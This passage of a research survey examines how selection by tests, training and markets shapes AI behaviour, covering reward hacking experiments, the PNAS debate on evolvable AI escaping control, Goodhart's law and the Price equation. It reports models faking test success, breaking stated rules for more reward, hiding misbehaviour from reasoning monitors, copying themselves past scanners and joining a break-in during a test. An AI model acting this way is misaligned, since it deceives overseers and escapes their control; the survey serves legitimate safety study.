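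Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that cheating led to almost no wider misbehaviour. They used more varied tasks and didn't tell their two models about any tricks, but the models found many exploits themselves. One replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Yet on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests of wider misbehaviour, both models scored about the same after training as before, close to zero on nearly all of them. Even telling a model that cheating was evil, while still rewarding it for cheating, didn't make it misbehave more widely.

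Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour. Perhaps documents and hints about cheating teach a model to treat cheating as a single trait with a bad reputation, or perhaps the training was too weak. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

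These results support part of each side's case. Training acted directly on the model and still produced behaviour that nobody had rewarded, so Pope's distinction doesn't rule out the problem. But the spread of this behaviour depended on what the model had read and been told, which has no counterpart in the evolution of human desires. The tests also measure behaviour in invented situations. A model that frames a colleague in one of them may have acquired a lasting aim, or it may be acting like the sort of character it associates with cheating.

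### Could designers breed for morality?

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for making advanced AI safe. One is to evolve AI systems and, in each generation, keep those that are the most moral as well as the most intelligent.

Selection can change how animals treat others. Belyaev's foxes became tame, and Muir's hens stopped killing one another. In both cases, a gentler temperament was probably the simplest way to pass the test. A fox can't plan to act tame only until the experiment ends, but a capable AI system might be able to plan such a pretence, and selection would then favour it as much as real concern for others. Even Ofria's digital organisms, which understood nothing, passed his test and behaved differently elsewhere.

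Evolved kindness may also extend only to those an agent was selected to help. Floreano and colleagues' robots evolved honest signals when their colony's score determined which of them reproduced. The score did not reward a robot for helping a different colony. If designers breed AI systems for how well they cooperate within a team, the systems may become loyal to the team, which could make them more willing to cover for one another.

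Designers could try to select aims directly by inspecting something like Ackley and Littman's evaluation network before allowing an agent to reproduce, but they would need to be able to understand the network. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both networks with short lists of weighted rules, which should be easier to interpret, and average survival rose to 1,277 steps. They did not test whether people could tell from the rules what an agent was aiming for, and their agents were far simpler than a language model.

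Narrower standards of conduct are easier to select for. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small language model on tasks in which it could get more work done by breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on its use of an outside service. When rewarded only for the work, the model learned to break the rules. In one experiment, rule-breaking was advantageous in only a quarter of the training tasks, yet after 128 training updates the model broke the rules and got more work done by doing so in 97.9% of attempts on one type of task.

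Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the record of the model's actions showed a violation. Obeying the rules is the best strategy only if this penalty exceeds the difference between the best score the model can get by breaking them and the best it can get by keeping them. If those scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the penalty must be greater than 0.3.

The penalty's effect carried over to new situations. On 32 unfamiliar tasks whose requirements changed partway through, the model trained with the penalty finished the work without violations 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on the work alone. The model trained with the penalty also adapted when its permissions were widened, which suggests that it had learned to follow the stated limits and not just to do less.

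This worked because Shen built the tasks so that a program could detect every violation of the stated rules. Nobody can write such a check for morality in general, because people disagree about what morality requires and some wrongs, such as a well-told lie, leave no trace in the record. Breeders who relied on human judges instead would select for whatever those judges approve of, including lies they fail to notice.

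## What happens when AI models are selected by tests, users and markets?

People already select AI models much as breeders select hens, though few think of it as breeding. Developers release the version that does best on tests, customers keep using models that finish their work, and platforms block models that break their rules.

AI models meet Lewontin's three conditions, at least loosely. Developers create variation when they train a model further, change its data or rewrite its instructions. Some versions spread more than others, and a new version resembles the old one because it usually reuses some of the old one's design, data or output. Selection also happens during training. As Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *Alignment by Socialization*, a training program can run many copies of a model, carry those that earn a reward into the next round and drop the rest.

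Unlike hens, models pass on what they have learned, because a copy includes everything that training changed. It is also less clear what counts as a model's offspring. A popular chatbot may run as a million copies at once and still leave no successor if its developer builds the next model from a different one.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS that this process could escape human control (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control weakens.

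Muir's hens and AlphaEvolve's programs are both examples of breeder scenarios. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes Tierra, one of the PNAS paper's examples of an ecosystem. In this simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Without anyone scoring them, they have evolved parasites, and parasites of those parasites.

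Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that current research is moving towards the second scenario and that even the first is riskier with AI than with livestock. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, so the farmer loses no control. Developers, however, select AI for intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that this will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

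### Why imperfect limits favour escape

The press release also warns that any imperfect limit on reproduction selects most strongly for whatever gets around it. Antibiotics do this when they kill ordinary bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose a company finds a million unauthorized copies of an agent on its computers. Ten happen to have a difference that hides them from the company's scanner, and any copies they make inherit it. The scanner deletes 99.9% of the others.

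| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Hidden share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first scan | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% |
| After the first scan | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| After the survivors multiply a thousandfold | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| After the second scan | 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

A scanner that catches more of the ordinary copies leaves fewer agents, but it also makes the hidden ones dominant sooner. This happens only if the survivors can multiply. If no copy can start another without a person's permission, the number of hidden copies stays at ten. For this reason, the PNAS paper mainly recommends central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, which the press release says must be "absolute and complete".

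A similar effect can occur in training, even though nothing copies itself there. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Baker and others penalized models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. When the pressure was strong enough, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it.

### The case for domestication

Boudry replied in PNAS in July 2026. He had already written on the subject with the philosopher Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine*, which answers the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armies already exposes AI to natural selection and will make it selfish. Boudry and Friederich (2025) argue that human-directed selection is closer to domestication, because people with foresight choose which systems to keep, and most of them want obedient and helpful ones. But the two philosophers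 agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they "go feral", meaning they reproduce without human supervision.

On this view, what matters is who controls reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* calls house cats only partly domesticated because most roam unsupervised. The PNAS paper treats the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, but to Boudry it looks like ordinary breeding, because people chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring.

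Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that anyone can copy and alter an openly available model, so hobbyists, competitors and criminals also select, often for traits the original developer tried to remove. Boudry answers that selection by many different people still counts as breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped crops and dogs without a central plan. A criminal who breeds a model for fraud may do a lot of harm, but the criminal's own aim still guides the selection.

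The distinction is sound but less reassuring than Boudry suggests. Breeders can only select against what they notice, and Ofria's test missed fast-copying organisms even though he controlled every birth.

### Which facts are in dispute?

Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close such agents are and how much the current kind of selection protects against them.

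Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and that such tests will miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is probably true, but notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. However, a single AI model can be used far more widely than any one dog. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has a 1% chance of revealing the failure, while a hundred million uses would produce about a hundred disasters.

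They also disagree about whether more intelligent systems are harder to control. Boudry points to chess computers, which now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can write code and use other computers.

Boudry argues that language models, having learned from human writing, produce deceptive text when a story calls for it and gain nothing by doing so. He adds that deception lowers a model's fitness, because laboratories retrain models that show it. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception comes from evolution or from training. For selection, whether a model "really" deceives matters less than whether deceptive versions get copied more often, which depends on how often developers catch them.

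Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and another in which they copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. Boudry expects a drive for dominance to arise only if someone programs it in or if AI systems go through "thousands of generations of blind selection". That may not take long, since an agent that copied itself once an hour would go through a thousand generations in six weeks.

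Boudry also doubts that escaped agents would be catastrophic. Computer viruses have competed with defenders for decades without either side winning permanently, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison is weaker for agents that can devise new attacks themselves, though defenders would have capable AI too.

Rana and Singh (2026) make a more practical criticism in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They argue that regulators can't act on the difference between a breeder and an ecosystem until someone defines measurable thresholds for when a system is evolvable enough to need controls. Without such thresholds, the two sides can classify the same self-improving agent differently.

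How to act in the meantime is partly a question of values. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against irreversible damage. Boudry replies that people also die when precaution blocks something useful, such as nuclear energy or vaccines.

### A simulation of deceptive beliefs

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a simple model to examine whether ordinary testing could spread harmful traits while people remain in charge. Each simulated AI has a set of "beliefs", and each belief is a pair of numbers, one for its true value to the world and one for how good it looks on a test. A belief is deceptive if its true value is negative but it looks good. Each test question involves a few beliefs picked at random. An AI's score is the average of how good those beliefs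 look, and AIs with higher scores leave more copies.

In the simplest version, the copies are exact and both numbers follow bell curves. Eicher varied how strongly looks correlate with true value and how strongly the score affects copying, and ran each combination 50 times.

| | Final true value | Final share of deceptive beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of 0 | −0.03 | 35% |
| Correlation of 1 | 0.40 | 0% |
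| Across all strengths of selection | 0.17 to 0.23 | 19% to 21% |

The correlation mattered far more than the strength of selection. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner. Choosing more strictly among the same AIs doesn't make the test a better measure of true value.

The average test score hardly changed with the correlation. It ended between 0.39 and 0.43, whether the winning AIs were as good as their scores suggested or had slightly negative value. A developer who watched only the scores could not have told that anything was wrong.

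Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs had an average true value of 0.7 and deceptive ones −0.7, but both had an apparent value of 0.7. Neutral beliefs had a true value of 0.1 and an apparent value of 0.2. When deceptive beliefs made up 10% of the starting population, they made up 32% of the final one.

The rise from 10% to 32% is not quite a tripling, because the two percentages count different things. The 10% covers only beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% covers beliefs from any cluster that have a negative value and a good appearance. The neutral cluster's average value is close to zero, so many of its beliefs would have counted as deceptive from the beginning. When the deceptive cluster supplied half of the beliefs, the final share was 55%, a much smaller rise.

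The model is also very artificial. It involves no language models and leaves out angry customers and recalls, so an AI never gets fewer copies because its beliefs cause harm. The result follows largely from the assumption that the test can't separate benign beliefs from deceptive ones. Still, it shows that such a test gives no protection, however strictly developers apply it. In later versions with mutation, Eicher found significant reductions in deception only when the test questions adapted over time and the evaluators also became better at recognizing true value.

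### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Users and markets also test models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two fairly small open language models to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated members of the public chose between competing texts, and the researchers used these choices to train the models further.

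| Setting | Gain | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

Deception rose as a by-product of selecting for approval, even though nobody rewarded it and the models had instructions to stay truthful. Similarly, cows lost fertility when breeders selected them for milk.

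The side effects were much larger than the gains in percentage terms, but a large relative increase can still be a small absolute one. If one post in a hundred had contained disinformation before, an increase of 188.6% would bring that to nearly three. The audiences were also language models playing people, and what persuades them may not persuade real customers. Real customers can also discover a lie, demand a refund and warn others, which would lower a deceptive model's fitness. The experiment is good evidence that competition for approval can erode honesty even when models are told to be honest, but its percentages don't predict what would happen in a real market.

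### Why a lineage that always does the task dies out

Real environments may reward task completion at one time and good conduct at another. Brennan and colleagues model this with a lineage, a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, without knowing which the environment will reward. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%, and all copies in a generation face the same reward. Each copy that chose the rewarded option leaves m copies, and the others leave none.

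A copy can succeed at most 80% of the time, by always doing the task. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage dies out in the first generation selected for conduct, which happens after five generations on average.

Now suppose a share f of the copies does the task. The lineage multiplies by mf when the environment rewards the task and by m(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Its typical growth per generation is therefore:

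m × f^0.8 × (1 − f)^0.2

This is highest when f is 0.8. Here is what happens over ten generations with m = 2, if eight of them reward the task and two reward conduct:

| Share doing the task | Each copy's chance of success | Final size (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 99% | 79% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

In the 80/20 mixture, a copy succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but some copies always survive. Gamblers and investors use the same mathematics when they divide their money between outcomes to avoid losing everything at once.

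The advantage disappears if copies survive or fail independently. When each copy has its own customer, about 80% of the copies that do the task survive in each generation, and always doing the task is best. If all copies share one outcome in half of the generations, it is best for 88% of them to do the task. A regulator who withdraws a model affects every copy at once, while an annoyed customer affects only one.

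The fastest-growing lineage isn't especially well behaved, either. Whenever the environment rewards good conduct, four fifths of the lineage's copies break the rule. Its behaviour improves only where the agent can recognize its situation. If people never reward the task in a certain kind of situation, the best share of rule-breaking copies there is zero.

### How a valuable task can outweigh a rule

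A designer might give the agent a fixed weight for the task and another for the rule. If it always took the action with the higher weighted score, it would switch abruptly from one to the other, like the best designs on a sagging trade-off curve. Brennan and colleagues study a smoother version:

chance of doing the task = 1/(1 + e^(bC − aT))

T measures how much is at stake in the task, C measures how much is at stake in the rule, and a and b are the fixed weights. If a is above zero, a large enough T pushes the chance towards 1, however large b is.

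They tried this in a simulated environment with 144 kinds of situation, in which people never reward the agent for doing the task when C is 2 or more. The best weights for this environment are 2.18 for a and 2.98 for b. With these weights and C at 2.5, the agent does the task anyway 0.5% of the time when T is 1, 29% when T is 3 and 97% when T is 5. An assistant with such weights would almost certainly share a confidential document if the request were urgent enough. Setting a to zero stops T from affecting the agent, but the agent then does the task at most half of the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

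The alternative is an agent that learns from experience in each kind of situation separately. If it has met a situation n times and people rewarded the task on k of those occasions, it does the task with probability:

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

T doesn't appear in this formula, so a more valuable task can't outweigh the rule. The learning agent does worse than the best fixed weights at first, and overtakes them after about 1,260 generations, or nine encounters with each situation. After 20,000 generations, its chance of breaking a rule in a situation where people never reward the task is about 0.7%. But in a situation it has never met, n and k are both zero, so the chance is 50%. An agent that treats new situations like similar old ones can do better, if it judges the similarity well.

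Brennan and colleagues call this learning socialization when people supply the rewards. How well it works depends on what those people reward, and the same agent would learn to mislead if it learned from El and Zou's audiences.

### How later training wears down good conduct

Developers often train agents in a sandbox, a closed test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. The lineage that always does the task grows fastest there, even though it would die out elsewhere.

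Suppose an agent has met a situation 139 times and people rewarded it for following the rule every time. Its chance of breaking the rule is 1/141, or 0.7%. It then meets the same situation in a sandbox that rewards only completing the task. The formula puts its chance of breaking the rule at 16/156, or 10%, after 15 sandbox encounters, and at 50% after 139. With twice as much good experience, the agent would need twice as many sandbox encounters to reach 50%, but violations would become common well before then. An agent that counts only its last 20 encounters reaches 50% after ten in the sandbox.

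Neural networks don't keep such counts. Brennan and colleagues' experiments with small networks suggest that the training target and the retention of experience both matter, but the researchers don't claim that deployed language models work the same way. They also discuss an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a cybersecurity test and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measured success by a single result, and the intended way to achieve it was blocked for between 30% and 40% of the targets. They say this fits the model's account of what a sandbox favours but doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

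A designer can also build in an absolute prohibition that sandbox training cannot weaken. Brennan and colleagues see a case for this where one violation could end the whole deployment. But if the prohibition is a mistake, the agent can't unlearn it. In their model, a lineage that never takes an action dies out the first time the environment rewards that action.

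## When does selecting on a measure raise the goal behind it?

Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs raises a farm's output in one flock and lowers it in another. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that shows exactly how the two cases differ. It applies to hens, programs and AI models because it requires only a record of how many copies each variant left and what those copies were like.

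### The Price equation

Suppose each variant has a value U for the designers' goal, whether or not anyone can measure it. For a hen, U could be what she adds to the farm's output. A variant leaves w copies, whose goal values differ from its own by ΔU on average. E denotes an average over the present population, w̄ the average number of copies, and Ū the average goal value.

Every copy counts once in the next generation, so the new average is:

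E(w(U + ΔU))/w̄ = E(wU)/w̄ + E(wΔU)/w̄

The covariance of w and U is E(wU) − w̄Ū. Putting that into the formula and subtracting the old average, Ū, leaves:

change in Ū = Cov(w,U)/w̄ + E(wΔU)/w̄

The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive when variants that serve the goal better tend to leave more copies. The second is the effect of transmission, the average gain or loss between parent and copy. According to *The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014), this second term includes every evolutionary force other than selection.

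The goal therefore rises in a given generation only if the covariance between copying and the goal exceeds any loss in transmission. The designers' score matters only through its effect on w, since the score itself is not a term in the equation.

In the flock that averaged 250 eggs, the chosen parents averaged 20 more than the flock, and their daughters averaged 6 more than the flock. If U is the egg count, selection raised the average by 20 and transmission lowered it by 14. If U is instead what a hen adds to the whole flock's count, the covariance of her own count with U is Griffing's V + (n − 1)C, which can be negative.

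Parents count in the transmission term according to how many copies they leave. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* gives the example of very sick individuals whose offspring would differ greatly from them, but who have none. They contribute nothing to the term. The same paper describes another way to divide the total:

change in Ū = Cov(w,U + ΔU)/w̄ + E(ΔU)

Here the covariance is between how much each parent is copied and the goal value of its offspring, and the transmission term gives every parent equal weight. A programmer can estimate that term by mutating each candidate once before selection.

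Selection and transmission often work against each other, as *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) notes, and progress stops when they balance. Suppose each extra unit of goal value, U, gives a variant additional copies equal to 10% of the average number. Selection then raises the average U by 0.1 times the variance of U each generation. If copying errors lower the average by 0.2 units per generation, it rises only while the variance is above 2. When the variance is below 2, the average falls even though the better variants still leave more copies.

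### Five variants

Five variants, equally common, have these scores and goal values:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The score matches the goal except for the top scorer, which has found a loophole. If copies are exact, the next generation depends on how the designer selects:

| Which variants leave copies | Average goal value | Change |
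| --- | --- | --- |
| All, equally | 2.20 | 0 |
| All, in proportion to score | 2.33 | +0.13 |
| The top three | 2.67 | +0.47 |
| The top two | 2.50 | +0.30 |
| Only the best | 1.00 | −1.20 |

When copying is proportional to score, w is the score itself, so w̄ is 3 and E(wU) is 35/5 = 7. The covariance is therefore 7 − 3 × 2.2 = 0.4, and dividing by w̄ gives the gain of 0.13. If the designer instead keeps only the best by score, the covariance is negative, even though the measure is the same.

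Imperfect copying can also cancel a gain. Suppose she keeps the top two, but copies of the variant worth 4 are worth 3.2 on average. The new average is (3.2 + 1)/2 = 2.1, which is below the 2.2 she started with.

### Why today's covariance may not last

Copying in proportion to score raised the goal, so a designer might carry on with it. With exact copies and the same rule in each round, this is what happens:

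| Rounds | Average score | Average goal value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 4.09 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 4.35 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 4.89 | 1.30 |

The goal rises once and then falls in every later round, while the score keeps improving. At first, selection mostly replaces variants that are poor on both the score and the goal, so the score is a reliable guide. As these variants become rare, selection mainly chooses between the variants that score 4 and 5, and the one that scores 5 is worse for the goal.

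Selection also moves a population beyond the range of scores where anyone has compared the measure with the goal. If mutation produces a variant that scores 8, a designer who has only seen scores of 1 to 5 may know little about how well it meets the goal.

The condition therefore has to hold in each generation. A designer who can measure the goal in a sample of candidates can recheck the condition every time. But the correlation between score and goal among the five variants is only 0.24, and she would need a sample of about 70 to distinguish that from zero.

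### An identity and its critics

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has criticized the way biologists use the Price equation. The equation is an identity that holds for any two successive generations, whatever caused the change between them, so no observation could contradict it and it can't be used by itself to predict anything. To calculate the covariance, the designer has to know w and U for every variant, and if she also knew ΔU, she could calculate the next generation's average U directly. To predict the generation after that, she needs a model of how variants arise, score and reproduce.

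Defenders such as Steven Frank, who wrote the *Natural selection* papers, agree that the equation is an identity. They reply that it is useful for separating selection from everything else, and that disputes about prediction concern the assumptions people add to it. Both points hold for a designer. The equation specifies what must be true for her goal to rise, and the table of repeated rounds shows that a favourable covariance in one round is little guide to the covariance in the next.

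In the 1990s Lee Altenberg applied Price's equation to genetic algorithms, which are evolutionary algorithms that usually also recombine candidates. Theorists had explained why these algorithms succeed by showing that pieces of code found in high-scoring candidates spread. Altenberg pointed out that this does not show whether the search will find anything better. That depends on how parents' scores relate to the offspring they can produce.

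For example, let U be the chance that a parent's mutated offspring sets a new record. Suppose half the parents score 10 and have a 1% chance, while the other half score 5 and have a 4% chance. Copying parents at random gives an average U of 2.5%, while copying them in proportion to score gives (10 × 1% + 5 × 4%)/15 = 2%. Selecting on score makes the next record less likely, as it did for robots that had to turn away from the maze's exit to reach it.

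### What the tail of the error does

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers have tried to work out when this is true by treating each score as the goal value plus an error.

Suppose a score is the sum of the goal and an error, and the two are independent, follow bell curves and have equal variance. On average, half of any advantage in score is then real, so candidates that score 2 units above the average are 1 unit above it on the goal. The top 1% by score average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on the goal. If the error varies more than the goal, the real share is smaller, but it is still the same at every score, so harder selection always brings more of the goal on average.

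Even here, the score's correlation with the goal falls from 0.71 in the whole population to 0.30 within the top 1%. The score is still good for finding that group but much worse for choosing among its members.

Other errors have heavier tails, meaning extreme values are less rare. Suppose half the candidates are good, with a goal value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. To score above 5, a good candidate needs an error above 4 and a bad one needs an error above 5. The share of good candidates among those scoring above 5 therefore depends on how much rarer the larger error is. The table compares a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential error that exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and a power-law error that exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³.

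| Minimum score | Good candidates: bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 89% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 77% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |

When the error follows a bell curve, stricter selection removes nearly all the bad candidates. With an exponential error, it has no further effect. With a power-law error, the share of good candidates falls back towards the 50% in the unselected population, because almost every very high score comes from an enormous error, and good and bad candidates are about equally likely to have one. The power law gives the best result of the three at a minimum score of 1, so a designer who tried only mild selection would get no warning of this decline.

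*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the results in the two outer columns. If the error is independent of the goal and the error's tail is light enough, the average goal value of the selected candidates rises without limit as the minimum score rises, provided the goal has no upper limit. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average returns to its value without selection.

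El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed goals that range only from 0 to 1. They found that when the error follows a power law, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. They suggest that in such cases a designer can safely keep as few as the top 14% of candidates if score and goal have a correlation of 0.99, but would need a correlation of 0.99995 to keep only the top 1%. These figures are rough and don't apply to bell-curve errors. When a few candidates are so good that the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the score becomes more reliable at the top.

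Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a network that imitates people's judgements, and add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this safeguard can also fail if scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in 10¹⁸ attempts, and the reward model gives that answer a score of a million. A model that gives this answer once in a thousand attempts raises its average score by about 1,000. It incurs almost no penalty because it otherwise behaves as before, which also means it is no more useful.

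They looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models and mostly found scores close to a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores, but found none high enough to make the trick worthwhile. They couldn't search every possible string, but the result suggests that heavy tails are not the main problem with these models. Yet in earlier experiments that they cite, pushing a reward model's score too far lowered the quality of the answers. They attribute this to error that was not independent of the goal.

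### When the error depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the assumption of independence. If goal and error follow bell curves with variances a and b and have covariance c, the real share of a high score is:

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

If a and b are equal, the share is one half whatever c is. But if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, worse candidates tend to have larger errors and the share is −0.25, so each one-unit gain in score lowers the goal by a quarter of a unit. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error (a > b). This rules out a negative share, because c can't be lower than −√(ab).

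Selection can also fail when the error averages zero for every kind of candidate. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within one unit of the average have errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. Very high scores then nearly always belong to ordinary candidates with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the goal value of the selected candidates returns to 0. A direct calculation gives 1 instead, because the best of the ordinary candidates need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. In either case, stronger selection eventually stops raising the goal.

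Heavy tails can do more damage when the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which low-value candidates have the largest errors, and the goal value of those selected falls to its minimum as the score required for selection rises. A lighter tail makes it fall faster. When the error's density falls with the third power of its size, doubling the required score divides the goal value by 4, and with the fifth power it divides it by 16. A designer therefore can't judge a measure by the tail of its error alone.

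El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran a simulation that is closer to practice. They scored 100,000 versions of a content recommender with a test that underestimated how far users' tastes adapt to what the recommender shows them. Test scores had a 0.8 correlation with real value. But the version with the highest score, 61,099, had a real value of only 986, while the best version had a real value of 56,539. They don't regard such a simple model as strong evidence about real recommender systems. It does show that the top-scoring candidate can be far worse than the best one even when score and value are highly correlated across all candidates.

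### Measures that never rank anything wrongly

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a kind of measure that is safe however hard a designer selects on it. It calls a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the true reward, unhackable if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

The covariance of w and U in the Price equation equals half the average, over all pairs of variants, of (difference in w) × (difference in U). If copying depends only on the score and never falls as the score rises, an unhackable score makes every product zero or positive, so the covariance can't be negative in any population of those variants. If the score ranks even one pair wrongly and higher scorers always leave more copies, a population of just that pair has a negative covariance. The five variants come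 close to this state once those scoring 4 and 5 have crowded out the rest.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. Raising the kitchen's worth to 3 makes that proxy hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, which is now worth more than both together.

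The safety of these proxies depends on the robot either always or never cleaning a given room. Suppose it can instead clean a room on some days and not others, and the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true goal. Cleaning the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day scores 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true goal, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

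Their main theorem generalizes this. It assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that rewards depend only on the current situation and action, and that the available policies include some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its probabilities. Then any unhackable proxy either gives all available policies the same value or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless two such sums increase in the same direction, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly the best by the proxy doesn't help, because they too can be adjusted slightly.

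A useful unhackable proxy exists if the set of policies is finite and the policies' frequencies of action don't all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the second condition to correct the original theorem. Programs of limited length form a finite set, so the theorem applies to many evolutionary algorithms. But its proof starts from the true reward and alters it until two policies tie, and a designer who could do that wouldn't need a proxy.

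The same 2026 paper extends the impossibility result to simulators. Even if designers score exactly what they want, a simulator with slightly wrong physics will rank some policies wrongly when the set of policies is large enough, unless it ranks them all as reality does or ranks them all equally. Cheney's vibrating soft robots exploited an error of this kind. For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee a safe imperfect reward don't guarantee a safe imperfect simulator.

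Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. A single wrongly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever encounter that pair. The definition also counts harmless cases in which something excellent scores badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes a definition that starts from a proxy correlated with the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that, under this definition, hacking occurs when the best policy by the proxy does worse on the true reward than a chosen reference policy. If the reference is the unselected average of 2.2, keeping only the highest-scoring of the five variants counts as hacking, because its goal value is 1. This definition is closer to what a designer fears, but it applies only to the end of the search.

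### What the score leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some distortion is inevitable whenever a score covers only part of what designers value. They adapt a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which employees neglect work that their employer can't measure. In their version, an agent divides limited effort between several qualities, and its choices depend partly on the score and partly on the designers' real goal. They prove that the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than the designers would want.

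Suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort. The best division is 50 and 50, for a total quality of 14.1. If the score covers only the first quality and has half the influence on the agent, the agent spends 80 units on the first and 20 on the second, and the total falls to 13.4. If the score has 90% of the influence, the agent spends 99 and 1, and the total falls to 10.9.

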